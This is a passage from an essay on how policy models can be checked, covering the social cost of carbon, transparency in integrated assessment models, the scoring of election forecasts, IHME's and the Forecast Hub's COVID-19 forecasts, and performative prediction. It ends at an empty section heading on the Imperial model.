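Gae and Dayaratna could not run one of their tests because of how the code was built. In DSCIM, each discount rate has its own set of damage coefficients, so a user can't simply type in 3 or 7 per cent. They asked EPA for the programs that estimate the coefficients, but EPA declined and referred them to the outside group that had produced the estimates on high-performance computers. They rightly call this a "de facto transparency problem". They had an executable model, which is more than Eisai had when it sued NICE, but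 still couldn't change the input that matters most. Their suggestion that agencies should host code outsiders can modify is sensible, whatever one thinks of their wish for Congress to ban the metric.

In 2026 EPA left climate damage out of its analysis because it said uncertainty would swamp the small effect of one repeal on global temperature. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack reply that small effects add up across many policies, and that analysts should model the uncertainty explicitly rather than ignore the effect. They estimate that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost $700 billion or more by 2050, while EPA had claimed a gain of up to $1 trillion for its whole repeal. Part of that gap comes from fuel savings rather than carbon.

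Other economists have found that reasonable changes also push the social cost of carbon up. Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek added the risk of five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, to a version of DICE, and the initial cost rose nearly eightfold. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner estimated that the usual practice of shifting every day's temperature by the annual average warming understates the damage to growth, because warming differs between seasons. Their correction is about 16 per cent. Heritage's analysts varied three assumptions and reported mostly reductions, but someone who suspected the figure was too low could use the same open code to report mostly increases.

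### Scenarios that never price the damage

An energy-system model has no damage function, but its users still need a discount rate, because the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit depends on how they compare costs paid now with costs paid later. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs 50 dollars, and that removing a tonne from the air in 50 years will cost 200. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future removal costs 17 dollars in today's money, so the cheapest plan is to remove the tonne later. At 1 per cent it costs 122 dollars, so the cheapest plan is to cut emissions now. Both plans are consistent with climate science, and they differ only because of the discount rate.

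In *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), many of whom build or use these models, describe the value judgements in them. High discount rates favour delaying emissions cuts and relying more on removing carbon dioxide later. Minimising total cost is also a value judgement, because it ignores who pays. By default, a model will place emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, which may be in a poor country that did little to cause climate change.

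In *Transparency, trust, and integrated assessment models*, Robertson (2021) criticises modellers for the "cloaking of value-laden assumptions" and of the uncertainty in their results, and says this complaint is about twenty years old. The database behind the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees was public, but Robertson objects that it left out critical input data and supporting documents, so outsiders could not reproduce the scenarios. Robertson argues that policymakers who don't know the assumptions have good reason to hesitate over the recommendations.

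The officials in charge of the IPCC's work on cutting emissions replied in *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Skea, Shukla and colleagues, 2021). They point out that the IPCC assesses scenarios and does not produce them. The structure and basic equations of most models are public, they write, but the published input assumptions are "patchy" and only a few teams offer code with training materials. They add that journals have no room for full lists of inputs. For its next assessment, the IPCC asked for more inputs, including the assumed cost of individual technologies, and appointed critics of the models as authors.

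Much of this reply is fair, but it is mainly about how much modellers disclose. Skea and colleagues concede that modellers understand their own strategies well and could explain them better to others, and they mention recent criticism of the discount rate. A reader given all the inputs of an energy-system model would still need to be told which five determine the result. The most useful measure of progress they list is whether policymakers show that they understand the consequences of the main methodological choices. Publishing more files would not be enough to achieve this.

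Policymakers could miss the assumptions about biomass in climate models. Modellers assume that farmers can grow crops on a vast scale, that power stations will burn them and that engineers will bury the carbon dioxide, which removes carbon from the air. According to the IPCC's 2022 assessment, this technique removes between 30 and 780 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 in the pathways that hold warming to about 1.5 degrees and report such removal. Even the low end is nearly a year of the world's present carbon dioxide emissions. Nearly all the pathways rely on the technique, but one of the IPCC's four illustrative pathways in 2018 did not, because its makers assumed that demand for energy would fall steeply. Whether people would accept such a fall, or give up the land for the crops, is a political question. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters have argued that the prominence of future removal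 in these scenarios weakens the case for cutting emissions early.

Agreement between models is less reassuring than it seems. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 937 of the 1,336 scenarios in the IPCC's last assessment came from comparison projects, in which several teams run the same experiment under a common protocol. These projects can reveal differences between models, but every team adopts any value judgement in the protocol. The organisers usually invite participants or require them to belong to a funded consortium, and European projects have dominated recent rounds.

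Fujimori and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios reflect their developers' "views or value judgements", which vary with culture and background. They propose opening the process to any team. A coordinating body would approve each project, and the organisers would publish the protocol for comment before any modelling began. Teams would then submit scenarios to a common database, pass automated quality checks and release the data with the resulting papers. The comment stage is the most promising part, because outsiders could object to a discount rate or a limit on biomass while there was still time to add a second version. The proposal has no funding yet, and Fujimori and colleagues admit that it would slow research. Publishing protocols will also do little for countries that have no modellers to read them.

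### Is a bad number better than none?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks more disclosure would not fix the main problem. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), he argues that damage-pricing models have almost no value for setting policy. He says modellers can choose the discount rate more or less freely, and their damage functions rest on neither theory nor data once warming goes much beyond what people have experienced. The models are worst at describing the possibility of a catastrophe, which ought to matter most. An estimate from 10,000 computer runs still looks like a scientific result, so officials may have more confidence in it than the modellers do. If Pindyck is right, publishing the code could make matters worse by lending respectability to guesses.

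In a memo to agencies, Clark similarly argues that putting a money value on emissions "would simply mislead the American public", since officials would weigh highly uncertain dollar values against concrete costs. Clark lists eight uncertainties, among them population growth, future technology and how far human emissions are changing the climate. Most of these are questions of fact, on which evidence can accumulate. On the effects of human emissions, for example, the National Academies reported in 2025 that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. The eighth uncertainty is which discount rate to use, which involves deciding how much weight to give to people who aren't born yet, and research can't settle that for a government.

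Pindyck and Clark draw opposite conclusions from the same doubts. Clark would have no number, while Pindyck favours a tax on carbon and would base the estimate on a survey asking experts how likely a catastrophic outcome is and what cut in emissions would avert it. That estimate would be cruder, but nobody would mistake it for a measurement.

The standard defence of the models is that any decision about emissions puts a value on them, even if nobody writes it down. If a rule prevents ten million tonnes of emissions, costs 400 million dollars and does nothing else, an agency that adopts it has valued a tonne at 40 dollars or more, and an agency that rejects it has valued a tonne at less. Written or not, the value rests on assumptions, but writing it down lets a court, a rival economist or the Heritage Foundation attack them and rerun the calculation.

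Officials can weigh a harm without pricing it, as they do with the loss of a species, but EPA did not do this for emissions in the vehicle repeal. It treated their effect on temperature as too small to matter and gave them neither a price nor any other weight. EPA was more willing to accept uncertainty elsewhere in the analysis, where assuming that buyers value only two and a half years of fuel savings moved the result by around a trillion dollars.

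The objection to false precision could also be used to exclude most benefits of regulation. According to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, EPA cited a "false sense of precision" when it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illness that fine particles and ozone cause. When it proposed the rule, which covers new power-plant turbines, it had estimated the health benefits at up to $670 million. The evidence on fine particles, which includes the Six Cities study and its independent reanalysis, is far stronger than the evidence for any economic projection to 2250. If it is too imprecise to use, analyses would still count the costs to companies, which appear on invoices, but few of the benefits.

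The defence is therefore a good argument against leaving the harm out, but a weaker answer to Pindyck, because an explicit number can still mislead if it appears without its range. A single figure of 190 dollars does not show that, on EPA's own settings, one in twenty GIVE runs gave more than 500 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2030.

### The manifesto of 2020

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, had already given an opinion of the social cost of carbon in a 2016 letter to *Nature* with the title *Climate costing is politics not science*. In June 2020, with pandemic models in the news, Saltelli and 21 co-authors published *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in the same journal. Their rules apply to any policy model, and the social cost of carbon is a good test of them:

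- Mind the assumptions. Modellers should vary all the uncertain inputs together, over their whole ranges, and publish the spread. Heritage's analysts changed one assumption at a time, which can miss combinations that matter, as the reruns of EPA's coal model showed.
- Mind the hubris. A larger model has more inputs to get wrong, and added detail can make it less reliable. DSCIM's detail is also the reason outsiders could not change its discount rate.
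- Mind the framing. A model reflects the interests and habits of the people who build it, so they should declare them and let those affected help to set the question.
- Mind the consequences. A number can crowd out other considerations, and modellers should not offer more digits than they can support.
- Mind the unknowns. Modellers should say where they are ignorant, even when a minister would prefer a figure.

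An agency could do most of this for the social cost of carbon on a single page. The page would show estimates for several discount rates, for domestic and worldwide damage, and for low and high climate sensitivity. It would give the median and upper tail beside each average, and state which choices are ethical and who made them. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) records a similar proposal for IPCC scenarios from a debate at a British climate conference. Modellers would publish separate families of pathways, some designed to minimise cost and others to put ecosystems or fairness first, and would state the trade-offs between them. Rachel Warren, who defended the models in the debate as essential, also wanted their data to be open. Another example from the debate was Vienna, where planners revised a model's route to cleaner home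 heating after surveys found that residents opposed it.

The manifesto is not binding, and an official who sees a page of alternatives can pick the one that supports a decision already taken, as Heritage accused the Biden administration of doing. Publishing the page reduces this risk because critics can see which alternative the official picked and ask why. A government can reduce it further by fixing the discount rate in advance for all its long-term projects, as the White House tried to do in 2003 and 2023. An official who wants a low rate for a climate rule must then accept it for dams, railways and nuclear waste as well.

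## Checking forecasts against what happened

People can check an election forecast on election night and a forecast of next week's Covid deaths a week later, but no event will ever show whether an estimate of the social cost of carbon was right. Those who can't inspect a forecasting model may still be able to judge it by its results, just as they trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. A track record can replace inspection only if it is long enough, belongs to the model now in use, and comes from cases that resemble the next one.

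### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. One event can't show whether they are. On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72 per cent chance of winning, and she lost. Candidates with a 28 per cent chance should win more than a quarter of the time, so the forecast may have been good.

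Calibration is also too easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives each party a 50 per cent chance before every election will probably be well calibrated, but those forecasts don't indicate who is more likely to win. The Brier score also rewards probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they point the right way. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

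The odds in this table, apart from the coin flip, come from *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). The last column gives the average score over many repeats of the election if Clinton's true chance was 72 per cent.

| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | Score if Clinton had won | Actual score | Average over many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
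| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| The New York Times | 91% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| The Huffington Post | 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The coin had the best score in 2016, which is no evidence of skill. Over many repeats, the accurate forecast of 72 per cent has the best average score, and the forecasts of 98 and 99 per cent do worse than the coin because each upset gives them a very bad score. But the averages in the last column lie between 0.20 and 0.27, while a single election can produce a score anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1. It takes a great many elections to distinguish such small differences from luck.

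### How an election forecast works

The best-known American forecasts combine the same ingredients. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe the model they built for The Economist, which goes roughly like this:

1. Average the polls. The modellers correct each poll for the polling firm's usual lean, for whether it used telephones or the internet, and for whether it sampled likely voters or all adults. Older polls count for less.
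2. Add the "fundamentals". A formula fitted to past elections predicts the vote from income growth, the president's approval rating and whether the incumbent is running.
3. Blend the two. In July 2024 a rival model had Joe Biden 2 points behind in the polls and 2.5 points ahead on fundamentals. With 70 per cent of the weight on the polls, Biden would lose the popular vote by about 0.65 points.
4. Link the states. If the polls overrate a candidate in Wisconsin, they probably do so in Michigan too, so the modellers make errors in similar states move together.
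5. Simulate thousands of elections with random errors of the right size, and count how often each candidate wins.

Correlation between polling errors in different states can greatly change the headline odds. Suppose the underdog has to win three states and has a 30 per cent chance in each. The chance of winning all three is 2.7 per cent if the results are independent, but 30 per cent if the polling errors are identical in every state. A modeller who underestimates the correlation will therefore be too confident that the favourite will win.

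Election forecasts influence campaigns, donors and the press more than public bodies. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that parties, campaign organisations and investors all watch them. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that these forecasts lower turnout.

### Published code and published output

The Economist put all the code for its 2020 model online, and FlowingData's *2020 election forecast* (2020) noted that the magazine was publishing its polling data as well. FiveThirtyEight described its method in prose but did not release its code.

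The Economist's openness let outsiders see judgements that a description could easily omit. Heidemanns and colleagues wrote that their results were sensitive to their starting assumptions, and that they had set the details of the links between states to get reasonable results. A sceptical reader could change those settings and rerun the model, as Eisai wanted to do with NICE's spreadsheet.

FiveThirtyEight's critics had to work backwards from its output, but they learned a surprising amount about the model. The statistician Andrew Gelman, a co-author of The Economist's model, found that FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 58 per cent chance of winning Alaska if he won New Jersey and a higher chance if he lost it, which makes no political sense. Gelman describes this in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, and says that such oddities affected only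 extreme outcomes, not the headline odds. He was frustrated that Silver did not seem to address them.

The Economist's model also had oddities, even though its code was published. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman discusses one of them, that the uncertainty about a state depended only weakly on how many polls it had. This pattern appears in an outsider's graphs of both forecasts. Critics can often spot a strange result from detailed output, but they need the code to find its cause or to learn what a different assumption would do.

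### Biden's odds in July 2024

FiveThirtyEight used a new model for the 2024 election. Silver had left the site in 2023, kept the rights to the old model and continued to run it in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. The site, now owned by ABC News and styled 538, hired G. Elliott Morris, another of the modellers behind The Economist's forecast, to write a replacement. The brand was the same and the page looked similar, but the forecasts from 2008 to 2022 were not a track record for the new model.

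In June FiveThirtyEight's new model showed a toss-up. After Biden debated Trump badly, Democrats began to argue about whether he should withdraw. FiveThirtyEight's polling average moved two points towards Trump over the next few weeks, yet its model raised Biden's chance of winning. By mid-July that chance was 53 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in Silver's model, while The Economist's gave the Republicans a 75 per cent chance. Ron Klain, a former White House chief of staff, cited FiveThirtyEight's figure as a reason for Biden to stay in the race.

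In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Silver acknowledged that he published a competing product and was no fan of Morris. In Wisconsin, he noted, FiveThirtyEight expected the polls to favour Trump by 2.7 points and the fundamentals to favour Biden by 0.2, but its combined forecast had Biden winning by 1.3, even though a weighted average of two numbers must lie between them. Nationally, the model seemed to put about 85 per cent of the weight on the fundamentals, although FiveThirtyEight's chart showed them to be less certain than the polls. Silver couldn't tell whether this was a design choice or a bug, and found Morris's explanation hard to follow.

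Gelman took the criticism seriously but was less alarmed. He thought the main disagreement was over how far opinion could still move before November. FiveThirtyEight allowed for swings as large as the one in 1988, while Silver and The Economist expected the small movements of recent campaigns. Silver had also mocked FiveThirtyEight's range for Pennsylvania, from Biden by 18 points to Trump by 17. Gelman pointed out that in August 2020 Silver's own model had given Florida a range from Biden by 18 to Trump by 14. He guessed that the Wisconsin forecast was a side effect of how the model linked the states, though he didn't rule out a bug.

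538's forecast went offline after Biden withdrew on 21 July. It returned on 23 August, giving Kamala Harris a 58% chance of winning. According to Semafor's *538's model mystery* (2024), the model had been largely ready for weeks, but ABC News had barred staff from disclosing much about the changes.

Five days later, 538 (2024) published an explanation, using Pennsylvania as the example. On the day Biden withdrew, Trump led by 3.9 points in the state's polls, and the fundamentals favoured Biden by 1. Weighting each by its certainty should have given the polls 74 per cent of the weight and Trump a lead of 2.6 points. The model put his lead at only 0.3. It had estimated every state and party together, linking them through a grid of 28,224 numbers, and it had little firm information except the fundamentals about how opinion might move by November, so its estimates everywhere drifted towards the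 fundamentals. 538 said the old model was "technically working as designed", and tests on past elections had revealed nothing wrong. The new version ran the polls and the fundamentals as separate models and averaged the results, so that anyone could see the weight on each. On the day of the explanation, the polls had 81 per cent of the weight. The site conceded that an academic statistician would not want to build the model that way, but said it was easier to interpret.

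Nobody can score the July forecast, because the election it described never took place. It was also the forecast that came closest to influencing a real decision, and the new model had no track record at the time. FiveThirtyEight's critics could only check the model by inspecting it, using a few published numbers and a chart.

Disney, which owned ABC News, closed FiveThirtyEight in March 2025, after the site's rebuilt model had been used in one presidential election. Around 15 people were laid off, according to Research Live's *Polling website FiveThirtyEight closes*. Morris wrote that ABC had told the staff not to publish anything new, so the planned updates to the polling averages stopped too. FlowingData's *FiveThirtyEight is shutting down completely* (2025) reprinted the statement.

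### Thirty-eight elections

Suppose that one forecaster gives the favourite an 85 per cent chance in every election, another says 70 per cent, and the first is right. Each time the favourite wins, the evidence for the first forecaster grows by a factor of 85/70, or about 1.21. Each upset multiplies it by 15/30, which halves it. With upsets at the expected rate, the odds in favour of the first forecaster after n elections are

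(85/70)^(0.85n) × (15/30)^(0.15n).

The odds grow by about 6 per cent per election and reach ten to one after about 38 independent elections, or some 150 years. Chance could easily make this take longer. After 20 elections with three upsets, the odds are only 3.4 to one, and a fourth upset in place of a win would cut them to 1.4 to one.

Gross overconfidence is much quicker to detect. In 2016 Princeton's model gave Clinton a 99 per cent chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight's gave Trump a chance 28 times as high as Princeton's did. Trump's victory was therefore strong evidence against Princeton's forecast.

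Grimmer, Knox and Westwood's *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (2024) calculates how long it takes to show that a forecaster is skilled, under assumptions that favour forecasters. A forecaster who picks the winner 75 per cent of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of having called more winners than a pundit who flips a coin. One who is right 55 per cent of the time needs 2,236 years. The paper also scores the probabilities themselves. If the favourite's true chance is always 89 per cent, a forecaster who knows this needs 28 years to reliably outscore one who always says 50 per cent, and 2,588 years to reliably outscore one who always says 85 per cent.

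State races look like a way out, since every presidential election produces a result in each of 50 states. But a forecaster who is wrong in one state is likely to be wrong in others. If ρ is the correlation between successes in any two states, σ² is the variance of a single result, and a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, the variance of their measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

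Adding states reduces only the uncertainty from errors that are independent across states. If the correlation between states' errors were 0.2, for illustration, 50 states would provide less information than five independent contests. Even thousands of counties with the same correlation would not provide more than five.

To test how much state results help in comparing forecasts, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as exactly true and used it to simulate 4,000 years of elections. They measured how long it would take to tell its forecasts apart from The Economist's by their accuracy. When they compared forecasts of each candidate's electoral votes, 4,000 years was not enough, at least on absolute error. With Brier scores for the states, it took 84 years, which is far shorter but still about a lifetime. A forecaster with better scores across the states may also be worse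 at predicting who becomes president, because a few swing states decide the election.

Beating a rival model in one or two elections is weak evidence that a forecasting model is better. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) reports smaller errors in swing states than FiveThirtyEight's from September 2020 onwards, but only for that one election. Across the four elections from 2008 to 2020, Grimmer and colleagues found nearly the same average error in the two-party vote for forecasts based on fundamentals (1.0 points) and those based on polls (0.9 points), although Silver has long argued that models based on fundamentals predict poorly.

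Gelman replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that accuracy alone can't rank reasonable forecasts, but thought the comparison with a coin flip overstated the problem because it counted only who won and ignored the predicted margin. A model that correctly expected a landslide in 1984 deserves more credit than one that made a lucky call in a close race, and a coin flip would have been an unreasonable forecast for 1984. Grimmer and colleagues answered that the old forecasts look reasonable in retrospect, but that even a forecaster who is right 85 per cent of the time would need 48 years to prove better than a coin flip. This repeats the calculation Gelman objected to, and his argument is more convincing here. But it doesn't help a reader choose between FiveThirtyEight and The Economist, as he acknowledges.

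In the same exchange, Morris pointed out that a coin-flipper doesn't know that Wyoming always votes Republican, and suggested a harder baseline, a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. The choice of baseline greatly affects how good a model looks. FiveThirtyEight's rebuilt model had a Brier score of 0.033 on past elections, against 0.25 for random guessing. But someone who was rightly certain of 40 safe states and gave each candidate a 50 per cent chance in the other ten would score 0.05 without a model.

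### The White House's Covid forecast

Fifty states that report deaths every day produce 350 results a week to check an epidemic forecast against. Forecast errors tend to be similar in neighbouring states and on successive days, so these results amount to fewer than 350 independent tests, but they can still expose a bad forecast within days.

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projected about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. Its model fitted American data to the rise and fall of deaths in Wuhan, and later in cities in Italy and Spain, whereas Imperial's CovidSim simulated infection. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* quotes epidemiologists who thought IHME's method unsuitable, partly because American distancing rules were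 looser than those in Wuhan.

On 31 March the White House announced that 100,000 to 240,000 people would die even with strict distancing. Deborah Birx, who coordinated its coronavirus task force, said the group had made its own estimate and that IHME's was very similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that experts believed IHME was a main source for the official range. Birx also said she used IHME's model to help persuade Trump to extend distancing to the end of April, according to Nautilus' *Be wary of a model that shows a decline in COVID-19 deaths*.

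Michigan Public's *5 Key Facts Not Explained In White House COVID-19 Projections* (2020) lists assumptions officials left out. IHME had assumed that every state would impose the full set of distancing rules within a week and keep them until 1 June, a month longer than the president's guidelines lasted. IHME's number was therefore a projection, though it reached the public much like a forecast. If a state had reopened in May and deaths had risen, IHME could fairly have said its conditions hadn't held.

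That defence is much weaker for a forecast of tomorrow's deaths, which a change of policy today can hardly affect. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) ignored the model's assumptions and compared its 95 per cent intervals for each state's next-day deaths with the deaths reported. If the intervals were right, about 5 per cent of states should have fallen outside them. On each day from 30 March to 2 April, between 51 and 76 per cent did. The forecasts didn't improve as the day approached either. For 1 April, the intervals issued three days ahead contained the reported deaths for 43 per cent of states, and those issued the day before did so for 24 per cent. Late reporting makes daily counts erratic, which may explain some of the misses, but the intervals should have allowed for it.

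IHME revised the model in early April, and its day-ahead intervals then contained the actual number of deaths in 74 to 100 per cent of states. Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates were no more accurate and that the intervals had become much wider. An interval of zero to a thousand deaths would be right for almost every state but would not help a hospital plan. The intervals narrowed after another revision in early May, and on 2 May they contained the actual number in only 45 per cent of states.

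The long-range figures did no better. In mid-April IHME's central projection was 68,000 US deaths by August. The United States passed 70,000 by 5 May, by which time IHME had raised its projection to 134,000. Theo Vos of IHME had defended earlier changes as well within the published uncertainty. That was often true, since the April range ran from 30,000 to 176,000, but a range that wide would have been little help to an official planning for 68,000 deaths.

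### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), began collecting COVID-19 forecasts from anyone who submitted them in a standard format. By May 2022, this COVID-19 Forecast Hub held 92 million predictions from 110 models. It asked for forecasts of what would happen, whatever governments did, though most teams still made assumptions about policy. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* notes that the hub put no restrictions on the information or code behind a forecast. A team could keep its model secret, but it had to submit its forecasts before the event and have them scored. Weather services also score hurricane forecasts this way, and ForecastBench does the same for forecasts by AI systems.

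The Hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, penalises both of IHME's faults. For a single 95 per cent interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. An interval of 100 to 140 deaths scores 40 if 130 people die and 440 if 150 do. An interval of 0 to 300 scores 300 in both cases. The full version combines several intervals of different widths.

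Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. The baseline was a naive model that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's. Ten of the 28, counting the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline. The best was the Hub's ensemble, which combined the forecasts of all eligible teams and had 39 per cent less error than the baseline. It was seldom the best model for a particular state and week, but it was usually among the better ones. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time. IHME's later model, which did simulate infection, had 21 per cent less error than the baseline, but its intervals contained only 59 per cent of outcomes.

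Two individual models came close to the ensemble, with 37 and 36 per cent less error than the baseline. An official in April 2020 could not have known which two would do so well. Using the ensemble did not require guessing, understanding every model in it, or knowing which ones were secret.

Models that forecast well on average can still fail at the worst times. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while an outbreak was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Case forecasts would give hospitals more warning, because cases rise before deaths, but they did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. At the state level, only seven of 22 sets of forecasts beat the baseline. While cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta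 and Omicron waves, the share of outcomes inside the 95 per cent intervals fell below half.

Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only on surges, when officials most need them, could reward a model that regularly predicts a surge, including in all the weeks when none comes. The CDC monitored the scores for every week as they came in. It stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after they repeatedly failed, and the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, had the worst scores of all.

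## Forecasts that change what they predict

Scoring a forecast against the outcome makes sense if the outcome would have been the same without the forecast. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on the forecast, but the outcome of an epidemic or an election may, because the people who bring it about can read the forecast first.

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the outcome it describes. A self-defeating forecast pushes the outcome away from what it predicts, and a self-fulfilling one pulls the outcome towards it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

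### Two numbers for one epidemic

Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody reacted to it, and people stay at home more when the health ministry forecasts more deaths. In thousands,

deaths = 500 − 0.8 × published forecast.

Suppose that when the ministry forecasts F deaths, 500 − 0.8F people die. If it publishes 500, only 100 die, and the forecast looks absurd. If it publishes 100, people relax and 420 die. The forecast comes true only if F = 500 − 0.8F, which gives F = 500/1.8, or about 278.

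Forecasters who wanted a good score for accuracy would publish a forecast of 278,000 deaths. They would be exactly right, but 178,000 more people would die than if they had published 500,000. The lower death toll depends on people believing the forecast of 500,000, which the ministry would know was false. If people felt misled and reacted half as strongly in the next epidemic, the same forecast would lead to 300,000 deaths instead of 100,000.

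The better choice is for the ministry to publish 500,000 as a projection of how many people will die if nobody changes their behaviour. That projection is true however many die in the end, and it gives people the same reason to stay at home. The ministry has to state the condition whenever it gives the number, or the public will hear a forecast and later conclude that it failed. It also has to be careful about adding that it expects 100,000 deaths, because some people will respond to the lower figure by going out. It should not aim for the largest possible reaction, because fear also keeps people away from work and hospitals, and the equation includes only deaths.

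### When a published forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in a 1954 paper about prices. Herbert Simon replied the same year in a paper about elections, in which a poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers still disagree about how strong both effects are.

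All three men asked whether some forecast equals the outcome that its own publication causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil drawing of a square, where the forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. A curve shows which outcome follows each forecast, and it can't be drawn from the left edge to the right edge without touching the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. So a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds to the forecast without jumps.

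However, governments often change policy abruptly. Suppose that 100,000 people will die with a lockdown and 400,000 without one, and that ministers will order a lockdown only if the forecast is 300,000 deaths or more. Every forecast of 300,000 or more leads to 100,000 deaths, and every lower forecast leads to 400,000, so no forecast can come true.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If the ministry assumes a factor of 0.8 and the true one is 0.4, it will publish 278 and 389 will die. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved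 economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Although the 1954 proofs refute Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, they therefore give a ministry little practical help.

By contrast, more than one self-fulfilling forecast can be correct. Palacio-Vera uses "trackers" for people who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If everyone believes a regulator's forecast that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails. If the regulator instead forecasts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so the regulator can't use accuracy to choose which to publish.

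### Scores that reward influence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where a model usually makes predictions about many individuals. In its example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records then seem to confirm its judgement.

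Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model on the latest outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it already fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining leads to such a model if people's reactions are weak enough and the developer's measure of error meets certain conditions. The epidemic equation behaves similarly. If the ministry first forecast 500 cases and then always forecast the previous outcome, the outcomes would be 100, 420, 164 and 369, and the swings would shrink until the outcomes settled at 278. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the swings would grow.

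A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the published forecast is 50 per cent, and each point above 50 in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to that chance. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the event then happens 75 per cent of the time, and its average Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83 per cent is too high, because the event then happens only 77 per cent of the time, but its average score is better, at 0.183. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the event more certain, and more certain events are easier to predict.

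The problem extends beyond the Brier score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not the one that comes true. A forecaster's track record may therefore partly measure the forecaster's influence.

Forecasts can be calibrated even when every one of them is far off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts, however people react to them, partly by choosing among forecasts at random. In the lockdown example, the forecaster could announce just under 300,000 deaths two times in three and exactly 300,000 otherwise. Deaths would average 300,000, as forecast, but every forecast would be wrong by at least 100,000.

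### How the Imperial model acted on the epidemic

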